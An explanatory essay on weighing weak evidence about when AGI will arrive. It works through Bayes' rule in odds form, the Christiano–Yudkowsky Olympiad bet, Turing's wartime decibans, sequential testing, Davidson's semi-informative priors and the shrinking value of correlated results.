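# Adding up weak evidence about when AGI will arrive

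## What makes an AI result weak evidence about timelines?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree, some of them by decades, about when it will arrive. They express their views as timelines, which are probability distributions over the arrival date. New AI results are reported almost every day. Most of them, including many impressive ones, should barely move a timeline, and a one-line formula from probability theory explains why. It is harder to say whether hundreds of such results together should move it a lot, and answering that requires first knowing how strong the evidence from a single result is.

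Forecasters don't all mean the same thing by AGI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses almost exactly the definition above. *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* defines it as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, requires AI that beats top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives that panel's median date as 2050. Lee criticizes the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Without one, nobody can grade the prediction or say how probable a given piece of news would be if the prediction were true.

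Most of the disagreement about dates comes from two accounts of AI progress. On the short model, AGI probably arrives within a few years. On the long model, it probably takes decades. People's actual views vary and often mix the two, but Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brings together writers fairly close to each. In November 2025, three AI 2027 authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for what they call strong AGI. That bar is slightly higher than the one used here because the AI must also be faster and cheaper than people. *AI as Normal Technology* expected humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

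Doing arithmetic on a whole distribution is awkward, so it helps to reduce it to one yes-or-no question, whether AGI arrives by the end of 2030 (the "2030 question"). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of yes is 65% under the short model and 5% under the long model, and a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the short model is right. Her probability of yes is then 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 5% = 20%.

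### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells her how to revise that answer when a result comes in. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the short model divided by its probability under the long model. If the result had a 40% chance under the short model and a 20% chance under the long model, the ratio is 2, and the odds on the short model double. The number of bits of evidence is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 1 is zero bits, a ratio of 2 is one bit, and a ratio of 4 is two bits.

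One bit of evidence for the short model doubles the forecaster's odds on it from 1:3 to 2:3, raising her probability for that model from 25% to 40%. Her probability that AGI arrives by 2030 rises from 20% to 29%. It would have risen to 33% if the bit had borne directly on the 2030 question. The effect is smaller because AGI could arrive after 2030 even if the short model is right, and could arrive by 2030 even if the long model is right.

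In a more typical case, a new system matches human experts on a hard, well-known benchmark. The short model gave this a 95% chance of happening by now, and the long model gave it 85%. The ratio is 1.12, or 0.16 bits, so her 2030 answer rises only from 20% to 21.3%. The calculation doesn't depend on how hard the benchmark was or how many people the score amazed. Even an impressive result is weak evidence if both models gave it a high probability, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1. Such a result is called weakly diagnostic. Failure on the benchmark would have been less exciting but more informative. The short model gave it a 5% chance and the long model 15%, a ratio of one third, so her 20% would have dropped to 11%.

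The two camps have surprisingly similar expectations for the near term. The *Asterisk* essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025 where people from both camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. Both camps expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and both think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 this will be true of every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. So another record on one of those tests does little to show which camp is right. A partial exception is a few benchmarks, such as RE-Bench (which tests AI research engineering), that the AI 2027 authors regard as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Their counterparts doubt that a high score on such a test means the underlying job is easy to automate.

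Not every AI result was expected, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) were the furthest behind, and AI experts somewhat less so. Quite a few results therefore surprised people in both camps, but shared surprise doesn't favour either camp. If a result had a probability of 2% under each model, the likelihood ratio is 1, just as it would be if both probabilities were 90%. If the probabilities were 2% and 1%, the ratio is 2, which is one full bit of evidence. A result that was unlikely under both models is mostly a reason to suspect that both are wrong.

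### The Olympiad bet

People rarely write down the two probabilities needed for a likelihood ratio, but they did for one famous result, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is the leading contest for school-age mathematicians, and about 8% of contestants get gold. In late 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI may kill everyone, argued about when an AI would do so. In February 2022, Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

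Here the rival hypotheses are the two men's views, and the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2.0 for Yudkowsky | 1 |
| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 1.095 for Christiano | 0.13 |

Christiano offered Yudkowsky one bit of "epistemic credit" if an AI got gold and claimed only an eighth of a bit for himself if none did, because both men expected four years to pass without a gold. Christiano would have had to win seven or eight unrelated bets of this kind to make up for losing one.

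He lost it. Shortly before the 2025 contest, traders on the prediction market site Manifold, in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, put the chance of gold by the end of the year at 45%. On July 21, 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced that Google DeepMind's system had solved five of the six problems within the normal time limits, scoring 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the solutions. OpenAI had announced the same score a couple of days earlier. Christiano confirmed the outcome, and the market resolved to yes.

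Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal might push his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to 40%. That would move his odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so the likelihood ratio is again 2, or one bit of evidence.

Both ratios are worth one bit, but they compare different hypotheses. The first compares Yudkowsky's view with Christiano's. The second compares two possible worlds as Christiano saw them in 2022, one where transformative AI comes by 2040 and one where it doesn't. For the second ratio to be 2 and the overall chance of gold to be 8%, he must have given gold a 12.8% chance in the first world and 6.4% in the second. Yudkowsky's 16% doesn't affect this update. Christiano also said he might go from 30% to 50% on a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI capabilities, which gives a ratio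 of 2.33, or 1.2 bits. How much evidence one medal provides therefore depends on which hypotheses are being compared.

The medal that an AI won was also a weaker version of the one he had in mind. He had said that his update would be "somewhat more limited" if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Neither company's system solved problem 6, the hardest of 2025. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years, and he had fixed a rule beforehand for identifying that problem. Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but under his rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3. The more confident of his two predictions therefore held up, but he got no credit for it because Yudkowsky had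 never given a probability to compare it with.

### How much of the bit to believe

Christiano first explained the one bit in terms of trust. Someone who had given the two men equal weight should, after a gold medal, give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter in the thread thought this was far too strong, because neither man had put much effort into the Olympiad question. The commenter would shift the weights by a factor of more like 1.05 (0.07 bits) if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano won.

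Christiano mostly agreed. He replied that the factor of 2 follows if he and Yudkowsky really are experts in a mixture, or are betting their credibility on a market. One reason to update less is that other evidence about the two of them is not independent of this bet. Another is that the bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people want to know whose model of AI is right. Christiano moved the passage about weights to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update very much.

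His second reason can be roughly quantified. Suppose an observer thinks there is only a one in four chance that the 16% and the 8% really came from the two men's models of AI, and that otherwise either model, worked through properly, would have given 12%. For that observer, Yudkowsky's model gave gold a 13% chance and Christiano's gave it 11%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.18, and the evidence from one bit to about a quarter of a bit.

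There is good reason to think the numbers were loosely grounded. In his later comments on the Manifold market, Christiano recalled that his snap judgement had been that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach. He raised his estimate a lot within a week after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs, though no AI had made any progress in that time. He also suspected that Yudkowsky had picked out the prediction of his that looked most wrong, which would make it a poor sample of his judgement. Still, he didn't dismiss the loss, and said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

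A larger set of forecasts is consistent with the commenter's view. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The superforecasters gave AI gold by July 2025 a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By the same arithmetic as the bet, the medal is 1.9 bits of evidence in the experts' favor. Yet across the 38 questions that have resolved so far, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks. This finding concerns the risk of catastrophe rather than arrival dates, so it doesn't settle the matter for timelines, but it does suggest that being right about a medal is little reason to trust someone's forecasts on bigger questions.

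### Close to 1 is not the same as 1

By the summer of 2025, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was weaker evidence than it would have been in 2022, because other news had already made it much less surprising. Before the contest, the research group Epoch AI wrote that a gold for AlphaProof "might tell us nothing". It put the chance of that gold at 70%, nearly all of it from brute-force proofs, and gave only a 5% chance to AlphaProof showing real creativity. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reviewed each problem. On a difficulty scale devised by a coach of the US team, the five problems that the AIs solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google had already reported solving a 30 that May, and AlphaProof had solved a 40 the year before. The contest happened to include almost no problems in the range where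 AI might have shown something new.

That argument is persuasive, though "didn't learn much" understates the result a little. Epoch AI had also forecast only a 5% chance that a general-purpose language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or produce a creative solution, and both companies' models solved problem 3. The problem was unusually easy for a problem 3, so the forecast was wrong more in its wording than in its substance. But according to the same analysis, the models showed a real gain in reliability, since they had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

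The July 2025 roundup *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes an exchange about whether the headline result should have changed anyone's views. Cole Wyeth wrote that it was obviously going to happen and was "not an update for anyone paying attention". Garrett Baker answered that "obviously going to happen" is different from happening at this time, with this announcement, from this company. He had been fairly confident that Google DeepMind would achieve it first.

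Baker has the stronger argument. The ratio is exactly 1 only if the two models give the same probability to what happened, including the date and the method, and two models that disagree about the next 20 years will seldom agree that precisely about a month in 2025. The ratio can also fall slightly below 1, because an advance that comes later than the short model predicted may count as evidence for the long model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from the AI 2027 team, estimates that events have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed of the team's scenario.

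A single result with a ratio of 1.05 between the models moves the forecaster's answer to the 2030 question from 20% to 20.6%, while a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it at 20%. Hardly anyone could notice that difference from one result, but it matters when results accumulate, because a thousand results with a ratio of exactly 1 would still leave her at 20%.

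## When do many weak results add up to strong evidence?

If a forecaster could simply multiply likelihood ratios, 14 results with a ratio of 1.05 would about double her odds on the short model, and a thousand would multiply them by more than a billion trillion. A thousand items of AI news can't justify that, partly because some of them will point the other way. Multiplying the ratios is also valid only under a condition that AI results often fail to meet, because one cause can push many of them in the same direction. But weak evidence adds up more slowly than it might seem even when the condition holds, so this section begins with that case.

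The bits from separate results can be added if the results are conditionally independent. This means that if a forecaster assumes the short model is true, learning one result doesn't change the probability she gives to another, and the same holds if she assumes the long model is true. The probability of all the results under each model is then the product of their separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratio for the set is the product of the separate ratios. Bits are the logarithms of these ratios, so multiplying the ratios adds the bits.

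### Decibans at Bletchley Park

Alan Turing used this rule against the German navy's Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center. His wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015, typeset edition) explains it with an invented medical case. In it, one man in five dies of heart failure. A certain man died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. These facts are respectively 2.7, 2.4 and 10 times as probable if the man died of heart failure as they would be otherwise. The unrounded ratios multiply to 64, or six bits, which raises the odds on heart failure from 1:4 to 16:1.

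Turing also stated the condition in words: if we already know that the man died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor must not make it more likely that he died in bed. This is doubtful in real life, because a long illness of any kind might lead a man to move his bed downstairs and also make him more likely to die in it.

Turing's unit was the deciban, a ratio of about 1.26, or a third of a bit. I. J. Good, his statistical assistant, thought that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive (Good 1979, *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*). Half a deciban is a ratio of 1.12, the same as for the benchmark result that had a 95% chance under the short model and 85% under the long model. If Good was right, that result is at the edge of what a person can perceive, and a ratio of 1.05 is well below it,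 so evidence that weak has to be written down.

The codebreakers worked with even weaker evidence. To find pairs of messages that the Germans had enciphered at the same machine setting, they slid one message along another and counted the matching letters. About one letter in 17 matches at the right alignment, and one in 26 otherwise, as Zabell (2023) explains in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*. A match is therefore 0.61 bits of evidence for the alignment, and a mismatch is 0.03 bits against it. Because mismatches are much more common, a correct alignment adds only 0.007 bits per letter on average. Enigma messages had at most 200 letters, so even the longest would give only 1.4 bits on average. That was too little, so Turing devised a scoring system for runs of matching letters, which common words tend to produce.

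### Stopping when the total is high enough

In Turing's sequential procedure, the codebreakers kept adding to the score until it was high enough to act on. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, arrived at the same idea independently while working on a problem from Milton Friedman and a colleague in a wartime research group, according to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, gave a rule for when to stop collecting evidence and decide. The investigator picks an upper and a lower threshold, updates the likelihood ratio after each observation, and stops when it crosses either one. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In many cases,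 that average is at most half the number needed by a test that fixes the number in advance, according to *Sequential probability ratio test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

Suppose a forecaster gives the short model odds of 1:9, a probability of 10%, and wants to know what would raise them to 9:1, or 90%. She needs a combined ratio of 81, which is 6.3 bits. Each result either favors the short model or counts against it. A favorable result has a probability of 0.6 under the short model and 0.4 under the long, so its ratio is 1.5 and it adds 0.585 bits. An unfavorable result has the probabilities reversed and subtracts 0.585 bits. The two kinds cancel one for one, so only the lead of favorable over unfavorable results matters. A lead of 10 raises her odds only to 6.4:1, so she needs a lead of 11, which raises them to 9.6:1.

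Getting 11 ahead takes far more than 11 results. Even if the short model is true, four results in ten are unfavorable, and each one cancels a favorable one. The average evidence per result is

0.6 × 0.585 − 0.4 × 0.585 = 0.117 bits

and 6.34 divided by 0.117 is about 54 results. (The exact average is 55, because the lead has to be a whole number and so overshoots the target slightly.)

That average of 0.117 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the long model from the short one. In general, the divergence is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability under the model assumed true times the logarithm of its likelihood ratio for that model. Turing used the same quantity to judge in advance how well his method would work. According to Good, he also noticed why one should average the bits and not the ratios. The average ratio in favor of a false hypothesis is always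 1, however informative the results are. For example, if the short model is true, the average ratio in favor of the *long* model is 0.6 × (0.4/0.6) + 0.4 × (0.6/0.4) = 1.

The number of results needed rises very fast as they become less diagnostic.

| Chance of a favorable result (short model / long model) | Ratio of a favorable result | Average bits per result | Results needed to go from 1:9 to 9:1 |
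|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 1.50 | 0.117 | 54 |
| 55% / 45% | 1.22 | 0.029 | 219 |
| 51% / 49% | 1.04 | 0.0012 | about 5,500 |

Shrinking the gap between the two probabilities to a tenth of its size cuts the average evidence to about a hundredth, because each favorable result adds fewer bits and favorable results outnumber unfavorable ones by less. If unfavorable results carry the same weight in the other direction, the thousand results with a ratio of 1.05 yield only 1.7 bits on average when the short model is true, compared with 70 bits if all thousand were favorable.

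These are averages, and actual results can differ from them a lot by chance. In the 60/40 example, even if the short model is true, there is about a 1 in 15 chance that most of the first 55 results will be unfavorable to it. Good called the variance "disconcertingly large" in the codebreaking work too. But if the long model is true and the forecaster's ratios are right, the chance that the combined ratio in favor of the short model *ever* reaches 81 is at most 1 in 81, however long she waits. This limit holds even if she checks the total every morning and announces her conclusion the first time it reaches 81.

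### Another month without AGI

The most common result, though rarely reported, is that a month passes without AGI arriving. Suppose the yearly chance of arrival is 20% on the short model and 2% on the long. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given month is then 98.2% on the short model and 99.8% on the long, a ratio of 1.017 in favor of the long model, or 0.024 bits. Each month's chance is already conditional on AGI not having arrived earlier, so the ratios multiply with no further assumption, and 60 such months give a ratio of 2.76, or almost one and a half bits. A forecaster who started with 25% on the short model would be down to 11% after five years without AGI.

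Unlike the 60/40 results, these months all point the same way until AGI arrives, so they don't cancel out. How fast the evidence adds up still depends on when the short model predicts AGI will arrive. Few people who expect AGI soon think it is equally likely to arrive in any year. Many expect it when developers have enough computing power, and computing power is growing. On that view, AGI was never very likely in the early years, so its absence in those years is little evidence against the view.

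The table compares two versions of the short model. Both give AGI a 67% chance of arriving within five years, but in one the yearly chance climbs from 2% to 41%. In the long model, the yearly chance stays at 2%.

| Years without AGI | Ratio for the long model, if the short model has a constant 20% a year | Yearly chance in the rising version | Ratio for the long model, against the rising version |
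|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 2% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 5% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 15% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 30% | 1.67 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 41% | 2.77 |

After three years the constant version has lost 0.88 bits and the rising version only 0.25, though by the fifth year both have lost the same amount. In year three, then, the fact that AGI hasn't arrived is a reasonable argument against the constant version but almost no argument against the rising one.

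### Davidson's version

Tom Davidson worked this idea out in detail for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only two things each year: how much effort was going into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. What should this person believe in 2021? (Davidson's AGI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.)

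In the simplest version, each year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. If the estimated chance for the first year is 1 in *N*, then after *n* failures the estimate for the next year is 1 in (*N* + *n*). Davidson took 1 in 300 as his central starting point, after looking at how long other ambitious research efforts took and how often transformative technologies appear. By 2020, 64 years without AGI had lowered the estimate to 1 in 364, a drop of less than a fifth, and the chance of AGI by 2036 came out at 4%. Laplace's textbook rule starts at 1 in 2 and gives 20%, but it also implies a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI within ten years of starting.

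The same failures can also help decide between rival starting points, but a long run of them is strong evidence only against starting points that made success by now likely. Davidson gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The years without AGI up to 2020 moved the weights to 39% and 61%, which is only 0.6 bits of evidence. When the two chances were 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the weights moved to 17% and 83%, or 2.3 bits.

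Davidson then counted each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as a trial. This gives many trials between 2020 and 2036 and raises his central estimate from 4% to 15%. Past failures are also stronger evidence in this version, unless serious attempts started late. One argument for a late start is that AGI was impossible until developers could afford enough computation to run something like a human brain for two weeks of debugging. In that case, every earlier failure has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and most of the update from failure disappears.

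Averaging over the versions, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that this would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, which it hadn't. Most of that drop comes from having fewer years left, not from a judgement that AGI is harder than it seemed. If the 8% had been spread evenly over the 16 years, losing the first five would by itself leave 5.6%. Even the 4.6% is not a sensible forecast for someone in 2026 who has followed the news, because the framework deliberately ignores everything that AI systems can do. Davidson listed this omission among the framework's weaknesses and granted that, for some people, what AI systems can do is the most important evidence.

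A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, called the approach "useless". The commenter argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that the trials need not be literal, and he tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. When both approaches were given the same chance of success in the first century, they agreed to within a factor of two after about 50 years. This is a decent defense of how the framework's estimates are updated after failures. It does less to support the first-trial probability of 1 in 300, which rests, as Davidson said, on highly subjective judgements and affects the answer more than anything else.

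### What stops the bits from adding up

Even independent results provide no evidence when combined if their likelihood ratios are all exactly 1. Much of the benchmark news that both camps expected has a ratio close to 1.

Selective counting is worse, because it produces strong evidence for the wrong answer. Suppose there are 100 unrelated benchmarks, and for each one the short model gives a 95% chance that AI matches human experts by a set date, while the long model gives 85%. If the long model is true, AI succeeds on about 85 and fails on 15. Each success gives 0.16 bits of evidence for the short model, and each failure gives 1.58 bits for the long model. Together, the 100 results give 10 bits for the long model, a ratio of about 1,100. A forecaster who hears only about the successes, all of them real, and gives each one the correct ratio gets 13.6 bits for the *short* model, a ratio of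 nearly 13,000.

AI news overrepresents successes, since companies announce the records they break and seldom the ones they miss. The best protection is to write down the list of results before they come in, as Christiano did when he fixed in advance which Olympiad problem would count as the hardest. A forecaster who has only the successes can still compare their number with what each model predicted, but only if she knows how many benchmarks there were. Historical comparisons have the same problem. Davidson listed 11 great achievements of science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years, and acknowledged that a list of successful fields is a biased sample. His optimistic reading of that record gave a 1 in 50 chance of success in the first year of research, which implies a 12% chance of AGI by 2036. His attempt to correct for the bias gave a first-year chance of 1 in 300,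 which implies a 4% chance by 2036.

Small errors in the ratios do little harm if they are as likely to be too high as too low. Good persuaded the Enigma codebreakers to round their scores to the nearest half-deciban after calculating that little information would be lost, and according to Zabell this halved the time the work took. Errors that all lean one way do much more harm, and a forecaster's sympathies are likely to push all her guesses in the same direction. Suppose 90 results really have a ratio of 1, but a forecaster who is fond of the short model scores each of them at 1.05. She will multiply her odds by 81, which is enough to take her from 10% to 90% on no evidence. If her errors had been the same size but random in direction, they would typically have left her about two-thirds of a bit off.

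Errors also push the total in one direction when neither model is right. In an example from Turing, three messages all had the letters VG in the same two places. He guessed the prior chance of a rule requiring this was 1 in 5 million, and calculated that the three messages raised it to odds of 60 to 1 in favor. He then called his own argument "to some extent fallacious" because it compared the rule only with pure chance. The letters might have been fixed for that day alone, or the cipher might have allowed four pairs and happened to use the same one three times. With the 60/40 results, suppose the true chance of a favorable result is 52%, as some third account of AI progress might predict. The total then drifts toward the short model by 0.023 bits per result, and after about 270 results the forecaster will typically be 90% confident in a model that is wrong.

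## Why can the likelihood ratios of correlated results not simply be multiplied?

When an AI developer finds a better way to train its systems, scores can rise on twenty benchmarks in the same week. A forecaster who multiplies the twenty likelihood ratios counts that one improvement twenty times. Correlated results still provide evidence, usually less than the product of their ratios but occasionally more. Probability theory gives an exact rule for calculating the amount.

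### The chain rule

For any hypothesis H and any two results A and B,

probability of A and B given H = probability of A given H × probability of B given H and A

Dividing this equation for the short model by the same equation for the long model gives

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B once A is known

Good's *Weight of Evidence* states the rule in logarithms, so that the weight of two results is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. This always holds, and it reduces to multiplying the separate ratios when the results are conditionally independent.

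The extreme case is one result reported twice. Suppose a company announces a record whose likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a newspaper repeats the announcement. Once the forecaster knows about the announcement, the newspaper story is equally probable on both models, so its ratio is 1 and the total stays at 1.5. If she scored ten such stories at 1.5 each and multiplied them, she would get a ratio of about 58.

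Most overlap is partial. For example, a new system might have a 60% chance of a good score on each of two similar coding benchmarks under the short model and a 40% chance under the long model. Each good score then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and multiplying the two gives 2.25. But a system that does well on the first test will probably do well on the second whichever model is true. If the chance of a second good score after a first is 90% under the short model and 85% under the long model, the second score has a ratio of only 1.06, and the pair has a ratio of 1.59. A bad second score would be more informative. Its probability after a good first score is 10% under the short model and 15% under the long model, so its ratio is two thirds, which exactly cancels the first result.

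The correlation that matters is correlation *within* each hypothesis. Two results can be correlated overall and still have likelihood ratios that can be multiplied. The unrelated results described earlier are favorable 60% of the time on the short model and 40% on the long. A forecaster who gives the short model a 25% chance expects a favorable result with probability 45%. After seeing one, she thinks the short model is more likely, so she expects the next to be favorable with probability 47%. The results are correlated for her only because each is evidence about which model is true. If she assumes one model is true, the first result doesn't change the chance that the next is favorable, which stays at 60% on the short model and 40% on the long, so multiplying the ratios is correct.

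### The effective number of observations

A simple model shows how much evidence many results provide together when they share a cause. Suppose each result is a score with three parts: a level that depends on whether the short or the long model is true, a random part shared by all the scores, and a random part unique to that score. The shared part might come from a new training method or a surge in computing power. Let *r* be the fraction of each score's variance that comes from the shared part. If the scores are scaled so that each has a variance of 1 under either model, *r* is also the correlation between any two scores once a model is assumed true.

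Averaging *n* scores shrinks the variance of their peculiar parts to (1 − *r*)/*n*, because those parts tend to cancel. It does nothing to the shared part, which keeps its variance of *r*. The variance of the average is therefore

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

The average of *m* independent scores would have a variance of 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of observations:

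*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*m* equals *n* when the results are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. In between, *m* rises as results are added but stays below 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5, a million results carry less evidence than two independent ones.

If the random parts follow a normal distribution, the average evidence in a set of scores is proportional to the effective number of scores. Suppose the expected score is half a standard deviation higher under the short model than under the long model. One score then provides 0.125 nats of evidence on average, or 0.18 bits (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits). Twenty independent scores would provide 3.6 bits, a likelihood ratio of 12, which would raise a forecaster's probability for the short model from 10% to 57%. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of scores is only 1.9,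 so the twenty scores provide 0.34 bits and raise her probability from 10% to 12%.

| Correlation within each model | Effective number of 20 results | Probability after 20 results, from 10% | Upper limit on the effective number | Probability at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 57% | none | 100% |
| 0.02 | 14.5 | 40% | 50 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 21% | 10 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 12% | 2 | 12.5% |

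(The probabilities assume that the short model is true and the average score comes out where it predicts.)

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a scatter plot of a few dozen points, removes about two thirds of the evidence in 20 results. The share lost grows with the number of results. At that correlation, two results are worth 1.8 independent ones, but a hundred are worth only 9.2.

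Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this formula for a decision maker who consults several experts with correlated errors, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". The result surprised people enough that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) wrote a note, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, to explain it geometrically. They said that one more correlated expert adds "usually very little". With a correlation of 0.5, a second expert adds a third as much as an independent one would, and a tenth adds less than a fiftieth as much.

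Correlations between experts can be much higher than that. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected figures from earlier studies, including 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. In one study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, at which the formula makes 13 people equivalent to 1.6. That figure is rough because the formula needs the correlation between their errors, which may be higher or lower than the correlation between their forecasts. Forecasters can also agree because they are all right. Still, ten experts' AGI timelines may amount to fewer than ten independent opinions if the experts have read the same papers.

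A weak result that is unrelated to the existing evidence can therefore add more than a stronger result that is correlated with it. Suppose a forecaster has one benchmark score and can get a second that is equally diagnostic but has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The second score would raise the effective number from 1 to 1.05. An unrelated result only a fifth as informative would raise it to 1.2, nearly four times the gain. Broomell and Budescu summarize an analysis by Hogarth that led to similar advice about choosing experts: adding people who lower the group's average correlation can help more than adding those with the best individual records.

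The formula assumes that the shared cause is equally probable under both models, but this may not be true of AI news. If the short model makes a general advance in training much more likely, the advance is itself evidence for the short model. The forecaster should then count the advance once, with its own likelihood ratio, and judge each benchmark score by its probability given the advance.

### Doubt about what a good score means

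A common cause can be an uncertain fact about the evidence, as well as an event such as a new training method. For example, forecasters disagree about whether benchmarks track real progress, meaning that systems with higher scores can do more useful work. If benchmarks don't track it, that affects how to read all of the scores.

Suppose a good score on a new benchmark has a probability of 0.8 on the short model. On the long model, real progress is slower, so the probability is 0.5 if benchmarks track real progress. If they don't, scores can rise without it, and the probability is 0.8 on the long model too. A forecaster who gives even odds to these two versions of the long model puts the probability of one good score on that model at 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. Her likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.65 ≈ 1.23.

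Ten good scores would give a ratio of 8 if she could multiply. The correct calculation finds the probability of all ten under each version of the long model and only then averages:

0.8¹⁰ / (½ × 0.5¹⁰ + ½ × 0.8¹⁰) = 1.98

| Good scores in a row | Ratio from multiplying | Correct ratio | Chance that benchmarks don't track progress, if the long model is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 62% |
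| 2 | 1.51 | 1.44 | 72% |
| 5 | 2.82 | 1.83 | 91% |
| 10 | 7.98 | 1.98 | 99.1% |
| 20 | 63.6 | 2.00 | over 99.9% |

As the last column shows, each good score lowers the probability of the version of the long model on which benchmarks track progress, and after ten good scores that version has almost no probability left. The other version predicts good scores as well as the short model does, so no number of them can favor the short model over it. This second version started with half of the long model's probability, so the ratio can never exceed 2. In general, the ceiling is 1 divided by the probability, given the long model, that benchmarks don't track progress. If a forecaster puts that probability at 1%, the ratio can't exceed 100.

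Suppose someone starts with a 25% probability on the short model and a 20% probability that AGI arrives by 2030. Multiplying the likelihood ratios would raise these to 73% and 49%, but the correct ratio raises them only to 40% and 29%. Further good scores would then barely change either probability.

Only the evidence for the short model has a ceiling. If five of the ten scores were good and five were bad, the ratio would be 5.2 in favor of the long model, and it could grow without limit if scores kept coming out that way. This is because the long model includes a version that mimics the short one, while the short model in this example has no version that mimics slow progress. Someone who holds the short model could add one, for instance by arguing that the tests miss abilities that matter for AGI, and the evidence from bad scores would then have a ceiling too.

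The ceiling of 2 is also strict only if the two predictions are identical. If the probability of a good score were 0.78 rather than 0.8 on the version where benchmarks don't track progress, the combined likelihood ratio would eventually exceed 2, but slowly. When the short model is true, each score provides an average of 0.0017 bits of evidence for 0.8 over 0.78, so one more bit would require nearly 600 scores.

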